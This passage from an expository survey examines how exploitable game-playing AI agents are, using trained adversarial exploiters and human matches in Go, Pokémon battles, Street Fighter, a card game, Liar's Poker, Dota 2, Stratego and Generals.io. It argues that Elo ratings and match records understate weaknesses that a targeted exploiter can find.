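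A month after Shin's match, the Chinese champion Ke Jie talked about this weakness on a livestream. Ke had lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017 and once said he would have little confidence against it even with three stones. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智* (2026) reports that he now thinks humans can beat the best programs by playing the fool. By his account, researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones, and people then found that they could also win by playing chaotic moves, letting the program follow along and wearing it down, even after giving it nine stones. He was clear that this is not winning by strength. His description fits the exploiter and Pelrine's games, so it is better read as a top professional's summary of known results than as new evidence.

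Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known the trick. That is harder to assess, because DeepMind retired AlphaGo after the match and the version he faced never played anyone who was trying to build a ring. ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, which learned in much the same way as AlphaGo's successors, do have the weakness, as does every strong Go program that Wang, Tseng and their colleagues tested.

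## Video games and card games: top-rated agents against trained exploiters

Attacking a Go program takes a lot of computation. Many video games and card games run much faster, and their agents often choose actions directly from a network without search, so a small group can rate several agents and then train exploiters against the highest-rated one.

### Pokémon

*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studies the format of official Pokémon tournaments. Each player brings a team of six Pokémon, secretly picks four for the battle and has two on the field at a time. Both players choose their moves simultaneously.

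The researchers trained agents on sets of 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams. For each set they compared three kinds of training opponent, which were the current agent itself, a random past checkpoint, and a past checkpoint drawn from the equilibrium mixture of the stored ones. With each kind of opponent, they trained one agent from scratch and another starting from a network that imitated human games. These six agents, the imitation network, three scripted programs and a language model made a pool of eleven. Every pair played 100 games, and the researchers computed Elo ratings from the win rates.

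Angliss and colleagues then trained an exploiter against the top-rated agent for each set of teams. Each exploiter started from the imitation network, because a random one might lose every game and learn nothing. The imitation network was still weak, winning only 4 of its 100 games against the top-rated one-team agent. After 3 million training steps, the exploiters won about 100% of their games against all four agents, so the agents' exploitability is close to the maximum of ½.

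For an agent that can play several teams, this figure is the exploiter's best result over all team pairings, so a favourable pairing may explain part of it. Pairing can't explain the one-team result, because both sides use the same team.

In the one-team pool, the ratings were a poor guide to match results. The top-rated agent, at 1,768, lost 83 of 100 games to an agent rated 1,717, so its exploitability was at least 0.33 even before anyone trained an exploiter. A scripted program rated 1,621 won all 100 games against a learning agent rated 1,573, although a 48-point gap on the usual Elo scale predicts a win rate of 57%.

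The results became more transitive with more teams. In the three-team pool, the top-rated agent beat all ten others, and its closest result was 59 games to 41. A developer who checked the full table of results instead of the ratings would have found no opponent with an edge over it, but the exploiter still won nearly every game against it.

The top-rated one-team agent also played people. It won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and some against a player who had qualified for the world championships. But strong players who faced it often enough learned to beat it.

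### Street Fighter and league training

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reports a similar experiment with the fighting game Street Fighter II, where both players control the character Ryu. The agents see only the screen. They all started from a policy trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent, and five methods then improved it through play against other learning agents.

The most elaborate of the five is league training, which DeepMind introduced in 2019 for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It is the best-known attempt to build exploiters into training. The league contains three kinds of agent:

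- **Main agents** are the ones the developer wants to keep. They play against themselves and against past versions of every agent in the league, meeting the opponents they do badly against more often.
- **Main exploiters** train only to beat the main agents. They can be poor players otherwise.
- **League exploiters** train against past versions of all the agents, to find weaknesses that the whole league shares.

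When an exploiter finds a winning strategy, a saved copy of the exploiter joins the pool. The main agents then play games that plain self-play lacks, and have to learn to counter that strategy.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league on StarCraft's public ladder, with all three of the game's races, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. DeepMind trained twelve agents at once for 44 days, each on 32 TPU chips. Nine of the twelve were exploiters, so most of the computation went into agents that DeepMind did not intend to release.

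Ding directly compared league training with simpler methods. To rate the agents, Ding put the ten best from each method into one pool with the built-in opponents. Ding then took the highest-rated agents from each method and trained an exploiter against each one with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives separate figures for agents that play on the left and on the right of the screen. The exploiters' win rates are averages over three runs.

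| Method | Training steps, in millions | Best Elo | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent, with one side learning more slowly | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO (opponents from an equilibrium mixture) | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

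On the left side, league training produced an agent rated 600 points above the one from independent learning, using 14 times as many training steps. The exploiter won 94% of its games against the league agent and 96% against the independent one, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On the right side, the league agent was rated 339 points higher, but the exploiter did slightly better against it than against the independent agent. The exploiters beat the shared starting policy 99% of the time from either side, so the extra training lowered their win rate by at most 11 percentage points.

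At one stage of league training, the right side's main exploiter beat every stored past version of the left side's main agent. The current version of that agent beat every opponent on the right side except its counterpart, so it had learned to counter the exploits the league had found. A new exploiter trained after the league finished still found another way to win. In Go, a newly trained exploiter likewise beat KataGo after its nine rounds of adversarial training.

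These agents weren't very good players. The game's built-in opponents, rated 1,395 on the left side and 1,541 on the right, had higher ratings than most of them. In human tests, players beat the agents fairly consistently by staying defensive and timing low kicks well. AlphaStar's league was larger and its agents were much stronger, so the 94% can't be used to estimate how exploitable AlphaStar was. The Street Fighter result shows that a league can add hundreds of rating points while its best agents remain almost as easy to exploit as before.

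### Evenly matched agents in a card game

*Legends of Code and Magic* is a card game designed for AI competitions. Each player builds a deck of 30 cards, and the two then battle without seeing each other's hands. ByteRL, a network that plays without search, won the 2022 competition. Two years later, Haluška and Schmid trained an exploiter that beat it about 90% of the time.

Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, describes a rival program that combines search with a network trained to imitate the competition's runner-up. On each turn, the program draws up several plans, makes many guesses at the opponent's hidden cards, plays out the opponent's reply for each guess, and chooses the plan with the best average result. This search is "unsound" in theory because it works out each guess as if all the cards were face up, so it isn't guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.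 Rubin wanted to know whether the search had made the program easier to exploit.

The program beat ByteRL in 51.35% of 10,000 games played under the competition's time limit, with identical decks for both sides. Without search, the same network won 26.8%.

To measure exploitability, Rubin repeated the earlier attack on ByteRL and applied it to two versions of the search program. In each case, an exploiter trained against the frozen victim for 250 rounds with a fixed pool of 32 decks.

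| Victim | Exploiter's win rate | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | 90.1% | at least 0.40 |
| Search with 16 guesses | 61.9% | at least 0.12 |
| Search with 64 guesses | 69.3% | at least 0.19 |

The figure for ByteRL is reliable because the original attack reached 90.4%. Rubin concludes that agents closely matched in direct play can differ by 28 percentage points against an exploiter.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because the matches and the attacks used different settings. The program scored 50.5% against ByteRL in a version that made 64 guesses and did not know which cards the opponent had chosen for its deck. In the attacks, the program knew the opponent's full deck. That knowledge raised its match score against ByteRL to 59.6%, so the attacked versions were probably stronger than ByteRL.

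Rubin also ran only one attack on each victim. The version with 64 guesses looks more exploitable than the one with 16, which would be odd if search protects the program, but one run per version isn't enough to tell whether the difference is due to chance. The program that won the 10,000 games made up to 384 guesses per decision, and its exploitability is unknown.

Even so, a gap of 21 to 28 points is large, and the exploiter trained equally long against each victim, so search probably made this program considerably harder to exploit by this method. A developer who compared the two programs only by the 51.35% would have called them almost equal.

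### Liar's Poker, where training did help

In Liar's Poker, each player holds a hidden row of digits. Players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s", and each must raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone else challenges, the bidder may make one new, higher bid. The players then count the digits, and the bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the bid was met or pays one to each if it wasn't.

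Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used RNaD, which Holeček and Lisý also tested, to train an agent called Solly by self-play on small versions of the game. In the version with two players and three digits each, Solly won 48 of 100 hands against experienced players, several of whom had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s. With three players, it won 54 of 100 hands against pairs of them. Neither result differs significantly from an even match.

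Dewey and colleagues tested how exploitable Solly was by training exploiters against checkpoints from different stages of its training. In the three-player game, one exploiter faced two copies of Solly and was scored by its average winnings per round, with a maximum of 2. The exploiters won about 1.0 against a checkpoint with only 10,000 training steps and about 0.25 against later checkpoints. Each exploiter had the same training budget, so Solly did become harder to exploit as self-play went on.

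That result alone doesn't show how much less exploitable Solly became. The exploiters were small networks (three layers of 64 units) trained for 1 million steps, while Solly had played billions of hands. If the later checkpoints' weaknesses take longer to find, exploiters trained for the same number of steps would win less against them, even if a best response could still win as much as before.

Dewey and colleagues tested whether network capacity was limiting their exploiter by training one with layers four times as wide, and it did no better. A shortage of capacity is therefore unlikely, but longer training might still have produced a stronger exploiter. Their exploiters also learned from scratch, whereas those in the Pokémon study started from a competent network. Dewey and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on exploitability.

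Part of the drop is almost certainly real. After 10,000 steps, an agent has barely started to learn, and its nearly random play gives away money in ways that any exploiter can find. The fixed budget leaves open how much Solly improved after that. Also, as the first section noted, equilibrium play guarantees less with three players than with two, because two players' strategies can combine against the third.

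A remaining weakness in Solly is clearer in the two-player version, where a trained exploiter won 56% of 1,000 hands against it, or 0.12 units a hand. Experienced humans won 52% of their hands against it, so testing only against humans would have missed most of the weakness.

In this version, it should be possible to compute an exact best response to Solly, which would show how much the learned exploiters missed. The game has only 18 possible bids, and a betting sequence can skip each one, include it as an ordinary bid, or include it as a rebid. That allows fewer than 400 million sequences, which makes the game far smaller than limit hold'em, where Johanson and colleagues computed exact best responses.

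### Superhuman claims that rest on matches

Developers have often called a program superhuman because of its match results. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, which corresponds to a lead of about 890 Elo points over the average opponent.

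Still, a few teams found ways to beat OpenAI Five repeatedly. Their wins were a tiny share of all the games and barely affected the overall record, but a team that knows a winning method has better odds than other teams. This happened even though OpenAI had not relied on plain self-play. OpenAI Five also trained against a changing selection of its past versions, as Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) point out in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*.

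Human matches are more informative about exploitability when the human knows that the program won't change and has time to look for weaknesses. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* about DeepNash, DeepMind's program for Stratego, a game in which two players move armies of 40 pieces whose ranks are hidden from the opponent. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a public website in 2022. Its opponents there didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could use repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players it faced. The championship opponents were also stronger, so the lower score may not mean that they found exploits.

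Sokota and colleagues set up a harder test for their own program, Ataraxos. Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships, played 20 games against it over three weeks. He knew it would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and received $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of his fee. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

Niemeijer had more time to learn in Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side. The Ataraxos network, playing without search, won 26, lost 21 and drew 3 of their first 50 games. The full program, with search, won 31, lost 14 and drew 5 of the next 50, although it used the same starting positions as the network he had just practised against.

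Given these results, there is probably no exploit easy enough for an expert to spot within a few dozen games. But the results don't rule out a weakness like KataGo's, which people learned to exploit only after Wang and colleagues trained an exploiter against it. Sokota and colleagues base their claim of superhuman play on matches against humans, not on tests with a trained exploiter.

The development of Ataraxos suggests why exploitability is worth checking. Training rewards Ataraxos for keeping its play random, and the reward shrinks over time. When it shrank too quickly, the network improved fast at first, but its play became predictable and often easy to exploit. The search had a similar problem. It evaluates moves by assuming that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, and a penalty keeps it from straying too far from the network's own choice. Without this penalty, the program's rating fell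 from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 of the network alone, because the search had tuned its moves to quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share. This problem was found by rating the program against a separate reference opponent, and a match against a copy of the program might not have revealed it.

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players move armies across a grid, see only the area around their own territory, and win by capturing the opponent's general. Straka and colleagues trained their agent by plain self-play for seven days on four GPUs, with no league, no human games and no reward except for winning or losing. The same checkpoint then played on the public ladder for two months in 2026 and finished first in all ten weekly standings. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games.

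Straka and colleagues also report that it beat the two highest-rated human players. It won 189 games to 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and 32 to 18 against shimatetsu.

This is better evidence about exploitability than a short exhibition match because Mithraaaa played 256 games against an opponent that never changed. If that were enough to find a reliable winning method, the humans should have done better in later games, but the agent won 12 of its 15 games against the two players after the two-month period. Among opponents who played at least ten games, the highest win rate was 9 of 21.

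The ladder record therefore doesn't show that the agent is exploitable, but it doesn't limit how exploitable the agent could be either. Ladder players mostly want to win their next game, and few would spend weeks on a strategy that works only against one program. There is also reason for caution because Straka and Schmid reported in 2025 that a Generals.io agent trained without extra rewards for gaining land and armies became too aggressive and easy to exploit. The new agent was also trained without such rewards, and the paper introducing it attributes its strength to much longer training.

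Averaging the network's weights may help the agent. The version that played on the ladder used the average over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. Straka and colleagues expect this average to retain the ability to play against opponents that the newest network no longer meets. This resembles fictitious play, but averaging a network's weights differs from averaging its policies, so fictitious play's convergence theorem doesn't apply. The measured benefit is a rating gain, which averaged 65 Elo points and shrank to 32 by the end of training.

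Straka and colleagues did not train an exploiter against their Generals.io agent. Doing so would not take much computation by the standards of Go. Training the agent took 672 GPU-hours, and the cyclic attack on KataGo took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. At the same ratio, an attack on their agent would need about 94 GPU-hours, or four days on one GPU. The ratio may be quite different in another game, but both groups have published their code, so others could measure it.

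Mistakes can also be found without training a full exploiter. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a method for this, MADRID, and applies it to TiZero, a strong program for simulated football. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and keeps a collection of game situations for each. It repeatedly alters a situation, estimates how much better a reference policy would do there than TiZero, and keeps the situations with the largest gaps. Because the search starts in the middle of play, it can find mistakes that an exploiter starting from kick-off would take a long time to reach. As with the composed Go problem that KataGo failed, such a mistake counts towards exploitability only if an opponent can bring the situation about in a real game.
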